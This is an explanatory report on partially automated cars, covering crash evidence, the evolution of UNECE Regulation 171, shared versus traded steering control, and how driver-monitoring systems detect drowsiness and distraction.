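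In 2024 IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance and police records for BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation, and they too reported little evidence that it was preventing crashes. By contrast, an earlier IIHS analysis found that cars with emergency braking and a collision warning rear-ended other vehicles about half as often as cars with neither. Any extra effect of automated steering is hard to isolate, because the cars that have it usually have newer emergency braking too, and often better headlights.

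Tesla claims that its system reduces crashes. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the evidence thinner than the company suggests. Crash rates per mile can mislead badly, whoever publishes them, because drivers tend to use automation on the easiest roads. Suppose that motorways have one crash per million miles and other roads have four, and that the automation makes no difference to either. If 90% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates per million miles are:

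- Automated: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes
- Manual: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes

The automation would appear to cut crashes by 58% even though it had prevented none. A useful comparison has to match the roads, and preferably the drivers, the weather and the age of the cars.

Partial automation may still have benefits, and newer systems may do better than those in the insurance records. But it hasn't yet been proven to reduce crashes, so a design team can't count on such a reduction to make up for drivers paying less attention. The team should fit emergency braking and lane correction to every car, and treat automated steering as a comfort feature that must not make driving more dangerous.

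### How Regulation 171 widened

UNECE has allowed more of these arrangements with each version of the regulation. It defines a highway as a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier or gap between the two directions of traffic.

| Version | When it applies | On highways | On other roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Since September 2024 | Hands on, and the driver starts or confirms manoeuvres | The same |
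| 01 series of amendments | Since September 2025 | The car may start manoeuvres, or let the driver take her hands off | As before |
| 02 series of amendments | Probably from January 2027 | The car may start manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off | The car may start manoeuvres while the driver's hands are on |

The 02 series has been adopted but is not yet in force. A UNECE working party endorsed the draft in January 2026, and the committee of countries that apply UN vehicle rules adopted it that June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that those countries then have six months to object and that an amendment takes effect unless enough of them do, so the 02 series cannot take effect before late December. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving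 cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 for the driverless-car rules adopted at the same session, and the 02 series should follow much the same timetable.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the new version also strengthens the requirements for monitoring drivers, adds provisions on speed limits and safe following distances, and requires carmakers to report safety-critical events to the authorities.

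Delegates were already discussing the next extension before the 02 series had passed. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, under the 01 series, on "highway-like" roads, such as dual carriageways that look like highways to the driver but admit cyclists. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's expert objected that the idea did not fit his country's road classes, and Norway's asked what it would do for safety. France's said that it was meant for the 02 series only. The working party sent an amended proposal to a vote in November 2026.

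Tesla has gone further by using an EU exemption for technology that does not fit the existing rules. Under this exemption, the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in April 2026. ETSC says the system combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself in towns and on rural roads, which even the 02 series does not allow. Seven other countries had accepted the system by October, and *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister wanted fast approval across the EU. Member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If they approve the system, EU law obliges the Commission to seek a matching change to Regulation 171, so Tesla's exemption could lead to a new rule for all carmakers.

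### The dispute over the wider rules

The case for the regulation is largely about trade. The European Commission argues that common rules encourage technical progress, bring economies of scale and keep the European market from fragmenting. UNECE also hopes to avoid duplicate tests, since a country that applies the regulation can recognise an approval granted in another (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, which helped shape the original text, adds a safety argument that the regulation emphasises keeping drivers engaged and telling them clearly about a system's limits.

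This argument has some merit. Carmakers would probably sell hands-off systems in some countries anyway, and a common regulation can at least make them monitor drivers and report crashes. But that is a reason to regulate such systems strictly, and it leaves open whether the car should start an overtake while the driver's hands are in her lap.

Norway's representative drew roughly this distinction in January 2026. He welcomed the better driver monitoring but expressed a reservation about the draft, because longer hands-off phases and manoeuvres started by the car may bring assistance too close to automated driving. The United Kingdom and Japan asked UNECE to pause its work until there was more experience with the systems it already allowed. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the automation specialist Frank Mütze calls the result a grey zone, in which the car does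 more of the driving while the human remains entirely responsible. ETSC adds that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly detect mental disengagement.

China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the last one. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data. By then the 01 series had applied for about four months, far too short a time to count serious crashes involving a few new models. The delegates who endorsed the 02 series that week therefore relied on its requirements for design, testing and monitoring rather than on evidence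 from road use.

Better crash data could settle much of this, but Europe is poorly equipped to collect it. ETSC notes that carmakers in the United States must report crashes to a federal agency that can investigate and order recalls, while the EU has no equivalent body. Approval authorities have agreed on guidance for exchanging incident reports through a shared database. This should help, although manufacturers will still supply the reports.

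### Eyes-off driving in 2025 and 2026

At Level 3 the driver no longer has to catch silent failures, because the carmaker promises that the car will recognise what it can't handle and ask for help in time. Keeping that promise is expensive, and the European carmakers that made it first have mostly withdrawn it.

Mercedes-Benz left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the updated EQS. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, explained the decision by saying that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' actual needs. Drive Pilot worked only in motorway traffic jams, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads. Its top speed was 64 km/h in the United States, though Mercedes had raised the German limit to 95 km/h. It cost German buyers €5,000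 to €9,000 and American subscribers $2,500 a year. An American commuter who spent eight minutes of each journey in a suitable jam, twice a day for 220 days, would have paid about $43 an hour for roughly 59 hours of use. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to produce Level 4 cars after 2030.

BMW plans to stop offering its Level 3 system on the 7 Series, and Stellantis has shelved one that it declared ready in February 2025 but never sold. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes the Stellantis decision to cost, technical difficulty and doubtful demand. It adds that a carmaker that takes over responsibility must test many more rare situations, build in backup systems and accept legal risk. The withdrawal may be temporary. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 "vorerst" (for the time being).

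Other companies are moving in the opposite direction. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors will introduce eyes-off driving on that model and then extend it to large petrol SUVs, pickups and crossovers, with no date for the wider rollout. Volkswagen has shown Level 3 on two cars meant for China, according to *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (Carscoops, 2026). The law is also becoming less of an obstacle. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the main car markets support the rules adopted in June, which require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Meeting that standard outside a traffic jam is still the main difficulty.

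Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system that changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, in towns as well as on motorways. The driver must hold the wheel and watch the road throughout. The new system does far more of the driving, but the driver remains responsible for crashes, whereas Mercedes accepted responsibility for those that happened while Drive Pilot was driving in a jam.

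## Sharing the steering between driver and car

Mercedes's new system requires the driver to hold a wheel that turns by itself. How easily she can correct the car depends on how the software combines her force on the wheel with the steering motor's.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor push on the wheel at the same time, and she can feel where the motor is steering. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and control switches when she presses a button or pushes hard enough on the wheel. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. A warning chime doesn't count as shared control, because the driver still does all the steering. One car can combine shared and traded control, for example with shared steering and a cruise control that switches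 off when she brakes.

Cars on sale differ in whether their steering assistance stays on when the driver steers. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of partially automated cars. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept assisting while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped steering. Most owners of all four makes believed that their assistance stayed on. A Tesla owner who believes this might steer slightly away from a lorry and then relax her grip, briefly leaving nobody steering the car.

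The owners also watched videos of their own make of car passing a pickup whose trailer had been weaving. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford and Nissan owners chose to stay hands-free 48% less often than Tesla and General Motors owners. The two groups hardly differed on an empty road. These choices show intentions rather than observed behaviour, and the four makes differ in more than their steering. But it seems plausible that people steer less when they have to switch the system back on after each correction.

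### How stiffness sets the force

Under shared control, two torques (turning forces) add up at the wheel:

total torque = driver's torque + guidance torque

The guidance torque grows with the car's distance from the path the software has planned. In the version that *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes, the software looks at two points ahead:

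guidance torque = K × (a₁ × sideways error at the near point + a₂ × heading error at the far point)

K, a₁ and a₂ are constants that the designer chooses. For a worked example it is enough to use the sideways error and a single constant *k*, the stiffness. A driver who wants to hold the car away from the planned path has to cancel the guidance, so she must apply this force at the rim, on top of the normal effort of steering:

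force = *k* × distance from the planned path ÷ radius of the wheel

Suppose the steering wheel has a radius of 0.2 m. The planned path leads into a motorcyclist the sensors have missed, and the driver must keep the car 2 m to one side of that path. The table compares this with an ordinary drift of 0.3 m, where the guidance is right and the driver needs the help. All figures are illustrative.

| Stiffness *k* (N·m per metre) | Push she feels after drifting 0.3 m | Force she needs to stay 2 m off a wrong path |
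|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 N | 10 N |
| 2.5 | 3.8 N | 25 N |
| 6 | 9 N | 60 N |

The softest setting is easy to overrule, but the driver may not notice its help. The stiffest helps much more, but overruling it can take more than the 50 N that UNECE allows. Capping the torque partly solves this problem. With the 5 N·m cap used in the 2020 experiment, the stiffest setting would still push with 9 N after a small drift, but the driver would never need more than 25 N to overrule it.

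OICA, the international carmakers' association, reports a bench test in which every participant agreed that a force of 50 N was easy to handle. But the test shows little about whether 50 N is low enough for a driver who has just looked up and has a second to act.

Some designs also stiffen the wheel as the error grows. A tutorial by researchers in the field, IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016), gives this formula:

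guidance torque = K_f × E + K_s × |E| × (x_c − x_opt)

E is the sideways error, x_c is the wheel's current angle and x_opt is the angle the software calculates as best. K_f and K_s are constants, with signs chosen so that both terms pull towards the planned path. If the sideways error and the difference in angle both double, the first term doubles but the second quadruples. An engineer who tests the override with small corrections will therefore underestimate the force needed for large ones.

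Traded control avoids this problem because the motor stops resisting once the driver's push passes a threshold. Difficulties arise instead at the switch, when the torque she was pushing against disappears, and again when it returns.

### The horse and the rider

Much of this work goes back to a metaphor from NASA's Langley Research Center. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park, late and unsure of the way, and having to stop to look at a map. A policeman on horseback crosses the same park with his attention on other things and hits nobody, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. He can feel what the horse is doing through the reins and the saddle.

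A rider can direct a horse closely with a tight rein or leave more to it with a loose one. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that a driver could move from loose to tight rein by gripping the controls firmly, and that a vehicle that cannot reliably determine its path should slow down and involve the driver more. They admit that riding takes substantial training, that horses need watching even on routine rides, and that nobody could yet build anything as capable as a horse.

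The comparison with a horse only partly fits a partially automated car. The policeman can look away because horses don't walk into trees, but a Level 2 car may steer into a motorcycle without hesitating. Its driver can keep close control, as a rider does with a tight rein, and feel through her hands what the car is doing, but she can't safely look away to read a map.

David Abbink and Mark Mulder, who developed shared control at Delft, turned similar ideas into design principles. The driver should always remain in control, though authority may shift smoothly between her and the car. She should interact with the automation continuously, not only when something goes wrong, and get continuous feedback about what it is doing and where its limits are. Sharing control should also improve her driving or reduce her workload. Abbink and Mulder advise engineers to copy how people steer, so that the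 guidance follows a path a human would choose and stiffens as danger rises, as a driver's arms do.

The gains from shared control over driving by hand are fairly small in ordinary conditions. De Winter, who argues against shared control in the debate with Abbink, cites a simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 cm from the lane centre with guidance and 8.7 cm without. The gains are larger in emergencies. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before reaching an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with guidance and 21.2% without.

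Abbink's main claim, however, is that drivers who share the steering can catch the automation's errors. He points to a 2008 experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all of those who had handed it over left the road. De Winter replies that the start of a bend is about the unluckiest moment imaginable for a complete sensor failure. The Delft simulator study tested a more ordinary error, in which the automation missed a motorcycle.

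### Twenty-four drivers and a missed motorcycle

George and colleagues compared shared and traded control using the same automation for both. Their 24 participants, students and researchers aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorized steering wheel. The pedals did nothing. On each 1.4 km run, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while five others came towards them. Everyone drove once by hand, then four times with shared control and four times with traded control in random order. The software followed a prerecorded path that led into a motorcyclist at a different point each time.

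Under traded control, the motor's authority dropped to zero when the driver's torque passed 0.2 N·m, about 1 N at the rim of a 40 cm wheel. The authority began to return after her torque had stayed below that level for a second. George and colleagues deliberately kept both modes simple, without warnings or takeover requests, so the results apply to these versions and not to every car that shares or trades the steering.

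After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The first five came from three of the four properties of meaningful human control. The researchers left out the property about where a car should operate, because it was the same in both modes.

| What drivers rated | What it was meant to capture | Which mode scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Ability and authority | Shared |
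| The car understood my intentions | Compatible pictures of the task | No clear difference |
| I understood the car's behaviour | Compatible pictures of the task | Shared |
| We worked towards the same goal | Compatible pictures of the task | Shared |
| I felt responsible | Awareness of responsibility | No clear difference, high in both |
| I felt safe | Perceived safety | Shared |
| I trusted the car | Trust | Shared |

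George and colleagues had made no predictions about the differences in the last column and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. They did predict how people would drive, and tested eight of those predictions.

| Behavioural measure | Prediction for shared control | Result (traded relative to shared, in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Faster | Confirmed (+1.33) |
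| Strongest torque the driver used | Lower | Confirmed (+0.57) |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Confirmed (−0.35) |
| Number of takeovers | More | Confirmed (−1.37) |
| Conflict between the two torques | Less | No difference found |
| Steering reversals per second | Fewer | No difference found |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No difference found |
| Distance from the planned path | More | No difference found |

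Two of the confirmed results, reaction time and number of takeovers, need care because the researchers measured them differently under shared and traded control. They timed a reaction under shared control from when the driver's torque began to oppose the motor's, and under traded control from when she gained authority, so the times aren't strictly comparable. They also counted every new moment of opposition under shared control as a "takeover", although no control had been handed over. The time to collision is better evidence because they calculated it the same way in both modes. It also favoured shared control, though less decisively (p = 0.03).

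### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they felt, but found only one of them. The more the two torques opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Slower reactions went with feeling more in control, the opposite of the prediction (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). The study did not detect the other 13 links, but with so few drivers it could easily have missed weak ones.

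With 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A simple correction is to divide 5% by 15 and count only p-values below 0.0033 as significant. The link between conflict and feeling understood meets this stricter threshold, but the reaction-time result does not. The reaction-time result is a surprising lead, and someone should try to replicate it.

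There are at least two possible explanations for why a stronger feeling of control went with later reactions. Drivers who feel in control may relax and notice the motorcycle later. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control produced both higher ratings and faster reactions. But their statistical model already accounted for the difference between modes, so the slope compares runs within a mode, where complacency could still delay reactions. They also suggest that a late reaction needs a big correction, which feels more like control than a small one. An exploratory result fits this second explanation. Under shared control, more conflict between the driver's and motor's torques went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.39), possibly because drivers felt most in control when they had overpowered the motor.

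The feeling of being understood is no better as evidence of what the car can do. The software in this study followed a fixed path and could not respond to drivers' intentions, yet drivers felt more understood when the motor opposed them less. A carmaker could therefore raise that rating by softening the steering, without improving the car's ability to detect other vehicles. The change may still be worth making, because a softer motor is easier to overrule.

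A design team therefore has to compare each driver's ratings with her own performance, because group averages would hide drivers who feel in control but leave little margin for safety. A driver who rates her control 9 out of 10 and avoids the motorcycle by half a second should worry the team more than one who rates it 4 and avoids it by three seconds, because the first has no reason to change how she drives.

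In written comments at the end of the experiment, some drivers described the forces under traded control as invasive and said they struggled to readjust after an abrupt takeover. Others said light, well-timed nudges helped them understand what the car was about to do. One driver felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another felt less responsible under traded control because their hands had nothing to do. The two people who sorted these comments agreed on only 38 of 57 factors before discussing their differences, so the list of factors is more useful as a source of ideas than as a ranking.

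George and colleagues turned their method into six steps for other teams. Their study covered only cases where the car was wrong, and they recommend studying cases where it is right. This section therefore illustrates the steps with one such case, a motorcyclist in the driver's blind spot.

1. Find a situation where driver and car may believe or intend different things. She wants to change lanes, but the car has detected the motorcyclist.
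2. Choose the properties of meaningful human control that matter there, such as compatible pictures of the traffic.
3. Decide which feelings to ask about, and write the questions.
4. Choose behavioural measures that should go with those feelings, such as how hard she pushes against the wheel.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the results.
6. If necessary, use the drivers' comments to revise the measures and questions.

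Since 13 of the 15 expected links did not appear, in the fourth step a team should also include a measure that matters regardless of how drivers feel, such as the distance to the motorcyclist, and set a minimum for it beforehand.

### Annoyance, and drivers who lean on the guidance

Conflict is also the main reason people dislike shared steering. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) notes that opposing torques can feel like an intrusion. De Winter cites a survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Traded control can annoy people too. In a test-track study, researchers had a car steer close past a parked vehicle, and drivers preferred correcting it through shared control to taking over completely.

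One remedy is to weaken the car's guidance when it conflicts with what the driver intends. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) describes a system that estimates this conflict from the torque applied by driver and car and from the car's sideways movement. Reducing the guidance during conflict made lane changes smoother while still improving lane keeping. But the same rule would weaken the guidance when a driver steers towards a motorcyclist she hasn't seen. A car would need to apply the rule only where it has detected no hazard.

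Drivers may also rely on the guidance instead of working with it. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the guidance when its strength was fixed. This helps if the path is right, but it is dangerous if the path leads into a motorcycle. Guidance that adapted to the driver's forearm muscle activity reduced the risk of leaving the lane more than fixed guidance did. Another study, which de Winter cites, found that people drove at an average of 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it, trading some of the extra safety for speed. This effect disappeared when the guidance faded above a set speed.

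### When the car is right

The argument for traded control is strongest when the driver makes the mistake. In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), a simulated driver with tense arms strayed up to 0.25 m from the intended path when driver and car agreed, and up to 0.64 m in one kind of conflict. On the road, that conflict could occur when a driver pulls out to overtake without seeing a vehicle that the car has detected.

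De Winter takes his numbers from a simulator experiment in which the car swerved to avoid a pedestrian. In one condition the software disconnected the steering wheel during the swerve, so the driver could not interfere, and in the others she shared the steering. If the automation is right in 99% of emergencies, he calculates, 1,000 emergencies would lead to the following numbers of collisions:

- Automation alone: 10
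- Shared control with strong guidance: 55
- Shared control with weak guidance: 228

Nearly all the extra collisions happened in emergencies in which the automation was right. It was wrong only 10 times, so at least 45 of the 55 and 218 of the 228 must have happened when it was right. Drivers either held the wheel still or steered the wrong way. Strong guidance prevented most of these collisions, but the experimenters warned that it may be too strong for drivers to overrule when the automation is wrong.

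Even if the car is right in 99% of all emergencies, who should prevail in a disagreement also depends on how good the drivers are. Suppose the car is wrong in 10 of 1,000 emergencies and drivers resist it in all 10. If they also resist it in 40 of the 990 where it is right, the car is wrong in only 10 of 50 disagreements, or 20%, and should usually prevail. If they resist it in only 5 of the 990, it is wrong in 10 of 15 disagreements, or 67%, and the driver should usually prevail. A team would have to measure the performance of both the software and the drivers for each type of hazard.

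Abbink accepts emergency braking and emergency steering, which act on their own and only at the last moment. He objects to trading continuous steering between driver and car while the driver is still responsible for catching errors. He agrees that traded control is better once a carmaker takes responsibility for the driving. Bastiaan Petermeijer, who weighs up both sides, reaches a similar view based on how difficult the road is. He would trade control on simple roads where the car can warn the driver well in advance, and share it where the car's limits are hard to predict.

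For a Level 2 car, this supports shared steering with a cap on the force the car can apply to the wheel, plus emergency systems that act alone on hazards they have proved good at detecting. The cap lets the driver correct a failure that the car gives no warning of, but only if she notices it. Petermeijer found little evidence that sharing the steering keeps people mentally engaged over long periods.

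## Checking the driver's attention and responding when it lapses

A Level 2 driver can correct the car's steering errors only if she notices them, so the car has to keep estimating whether she would. Its sensors track her hands, head and eyes, and its software infers from this whether she is paying attention.

### What each sensor can detect

| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
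| Steering torque sensor | Small turning forces from a hand on the wheel | A light, still hand, and anything the eyes are doing |
| Touch sensor in the rim | A hand on the rim, from a change in electrical capacitance | Whether the hand is ready to steer |
| Camera, tracking the head | Which way the face points | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Camera, tracking the eyes | The direction of gaze | Eyes behind some sunglasses, and whether the driver takes in what she looks at |
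| Camera, tracking the eyelids | How far the eyes are open, and for how long they close | Tiredness that has not yet reached the eyelids |
| Steering-pattern software | Long pauses and sharp corrections typical of tired drivers | Most signs of tiredness while the car is steering |

The last row matters because the EU's drowsiness rules don't require a camera. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from ALFIE, an EU-funded project on ethical AI, notes that new cars in the EU have had to warn of drowsiness since July 2024 and that many detect it from steering input. That method suits a driver who is steering, but she makes few corrections to analyse when the car steers, so a Level 2 car needs some other way to tell that she is tired.

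A gaze-tracking camera usually sits on the steering column or near the centre screen. Small lamps light the driver's face with near-infrared light that she can't see, so the system also works at night. Many times a second, the software finds her face in the image and uses points such as the corners of her eyes to work out which way her head is turned. It then measures where the lamps' reflections fall relative to the centre of each pupil, which shows how far her eyes have turned within her head. The software combines the two to find her line of sight and checks whether she is looking through the windscreen or at a mirror, the centre screen or her lap.

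If the software's estimate of the driver's line of sight is off by 3 degrees, it can still tell whether she is looking at the road or at a phone in her lap. But 50 metres ahead, a 3-degree error amounts to 2.6 metres, so the software can't confirm that she has looked at a motorcyclist rather than the empty road beside the rider.

UNECE requires Level 2 cars to check the driver's hands and eyes. The software may use head position if it can't determine gaze, or if the lapse can be detected sooner that way. While the system temporarily can't determine where the driver is looking, the car must not leave its lane.

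### Measuring how long the eyes are closed

Walter Wierwille and colleagues at Virginia Tech developed the best-known measure of drowsiness in the early 1990s. PERCLOS is the percentage of time during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils:

PERCLOS = time with eyes at least 80% closed ÷ length of the window × 100%

Researchers have used various windows and thresholds. The example below uses a one-minute window and a 15% threshold, with a camera that takes 30 images a second, or 1,800 per window. The eye-closure data are invented.

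| Driver | Closures in one minute | Images with eyes closed | PERCLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 blinks of 0.2 s | 90 | 5% |
| Drowsy | 12 blinks of 0.2 s and 4 slow closures of 1.8 s | 288 | 16% |
| Nods off once | 14 blinks of 0.2 s and one closure of 3.2 s | 180 | 10% |

The software flags the drowsy driver but misses the one who nodded off, even though her car travelled 89 metres at 100 km/h while her eyes were shut. PERCLOS is also slow to detect sudden sleep. An alert driver who closed her eyes and kept them closed would reach the threshold only after about 6.3 seconds, or 175 metres at that speed. A shorter window would react sooner, but a few ordinary blinks could set it off. The usual solution is to keep PERCLOS for gradual tiredness and add a separate alarm for any single long eye closure.

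In laboratory tests for the US road authorities in the late 1990s, David Dinges and Richard Grace found that PERCLOS, the proportion of time a person's eyes are mostly closed, tracked lapses in a reaction-time task better than the other measures they compared. But it can't detect a driver who has stopped reacting while her eyes are open.

### A buffer that drains while the driver looks away

Distraction needs a faster measure. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, designed an algorithm called AttenD that treats attention as a small store of time. Its main rules are simple:

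- The buffer holds at most 2 seconds.
- While the driver looks away from the road, it drains by one second per second.
- A look at a mirror or the speedometer costs nothing for the first second, then drains the buffer at the same rate.
- When she looks back at the road, the buffer waits 0.1 seconds and then refills by one second per second.
- At zero, the software classes her as distracted.

Here is how it handles a driver who reads a message in short glances.

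| She looks at | For | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Road | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Phone | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Road | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Phone | 0.6 s | 0, and the car warns her |

The warning comes 4.2 seconds after the driver first looked down, although none of her glances lasted longer than 1.2 seconds. A timer triggered only by a single long glance would have missed these repeated short ones.

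The same rules can be applied to the Ford driver in San Antonio, who looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds before the impact, in three glances. If his buffer was full at the start of those five seconds, the glances could have restored at most 0.7 seconds. The buffer would have run out between 3 and 1.3 seconds before the impact, depending on when he glanced up. A warning at 3 seconds might have left him time to swerve, but one at 1.3 seconds almost certainly would not have.

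Two seconds of watching the road refill the buffer completely, but a driver may need longer than that to work out what the traffic is doing. A carmaker could make the buffer refill more slowly in dense traffic or near junctions, but drivers would then get more warnings.

### How a 1% error rate becomes a nuisance

Suppose the software checks the driver's attention every five seconds. It wrongly flags an attentive driver 1% of the time and detects 90% of real lapses. On a three-hour drive it makes 2,160 checks, and the driver is inattentive during 1% of them, or about 22.

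- False warnings: 2,138 × 1% = about 21
- Correct warnings: 22 × 90% = about 20

Although the monitor judges attentive drivers correctly 99% of the time, more than half of its warnings are wrong, and she gets a wrong one roughly every eight minutes. At 100 km/h, the illustrative limit of one mistaken warning per 100 miles would allow about two on this trip. To meet that limit, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09%.

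Requiring two bad readings in a row before warning the driver would cut the false-warning rate from 1% to 0.01% (1% × 1%) if the errors were independent. They are not, because glasses that cause a false reading now will probably cause another five seconds later. Waiting for the second reading would also delay real warnings by five seconds. Errors tend to affect the same people, too. An average of 21 false warnings per trip could mean 105 for one driver in five and none for everyone else, so the team has to look at the worst-served drivers as well as the average.

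### From the first reminder to a stopped car

At speeds above 10 km/h, UNECE limits how long the car can wait before each step of its response. The table gives the limits from the original text of Regulation 171, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road | Distance at 100 km/h with eyes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder | 5 s, or 10 s if she is watching the road | 5 s | 139 m |
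| Stronger reminder, with sound or vibration | 15 s, or 20 s | 8 s | 222 m |
| Alert telling her to take direct control at once | No separate limit | 13 s | 361 m |
| The car starts bringing itself to a stop | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s | 500 m |

A carmaker may act sooner, skip steps or give several warnings together. The first hands-on reminder can be a picture on the display. The first eyes-on reminder must add a sound or a vibration unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the picture, because someone reading a phone is unlikely to notice it. A sound also alerts passengers, who may wake a sleeping driver. A vibrating seat embarrasses the driver less, so she may be less inclined to look for ways to avoid warnings.

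If the driver still doesn't respond, the car has to stop safely. Assuming a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s², stopping from 100 km/h takes another 14 seconds and 193 metres. A car that can change lanes after the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during this stop on a highway. It must be designed to head for a slower or emergency lane where that is safe. A car without this lane-change feature may stop in its own lane, where traffic behind could hit it.

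The rules before Regulation 171 were much looser. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) explains that under UN Regulation 79, the car checked only for hands on the wheel. It could wait 15 seconds before showing a warning and 30 before sounding one. After a minute, the driving assistance switched off, and at 120 km/h the car could have travelled two kilometres by then. Switching off is the wrong response to a sleeping driver because it leaves nobody steering.

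The 5-second limit for the eyes doesn't by itself stop a driver from looking away most of the time, because UNECE lets a look back at the road count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly read for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would look away 96% of the time without reaching the limit. UNECE therefore requires makers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but leaves the method to them. A buffer like Kircher and Ahlström's would be one way to comply.

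Lockouts are the last resort against a driver who keeps ignoring the rules. UNECE requires manufacturers to ensure that prolonged inattention disables the system until the next engine start, at least when the car has had to begin more than one emergency stop. This threshold is so high that a driver who looks up at the 12-second mark every time will hear many warnings but may never be locked out.

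### What the amendments change

The 01 series of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), lets a car omit the hands-on reminder (GlobalAutoRegs). A car that omits it relies almost entirely on the camera to check the driver's attention.

A further draft, which went to a vote in November 2026, would adjust the monitoring again. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a car could not start a manoeuvre if the driver had been disengaged for more than 2 seconds, well before any reminder is due. The summary also includes a 3-second limit for the dashboard, which seems to mean that a short look there would count as part of driving, whereas the original text never counts it. On "highway-like" roads, the car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before that type of road ended, or about 250 metres at 130 km/h.

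### The distraction warning in every new European car

Since July 2026, the EU has required a distraction warning in all new cars, including those without automated steering. Shu (2026) observes in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that this makes direct driver monitoring standard in one of the world's largest car markets. Mütze compares this requirement with Regulation 171.

| | EU distraction warning | Regulation 171, original text |
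|---|---|---|
| When it applies | In all new cars, from 20 km/h | While a Level 2 system is on, above 10 km/h |
| Latest first warning | 3.5 s above 50 km/h, 6 s below that | 5 s |
| Where the driver is looking | At least towards the lap or feet | Anywhere irrelevant to driving, and the dashboard |

In exceptional situations, the 3.5-second limit can be extended to 5 seconds. Mütze complains that regulators made this exception the normal limit for Level 2. He also finds it senseless to allow more time in towns, where a car at just under 50 km/h travels 80 metres in 6 seconds past cyclists and children. Nobody needs to look down at their lap for that long, though regulators may have wanted to make allowance for drivers who look around a lot at low speed.

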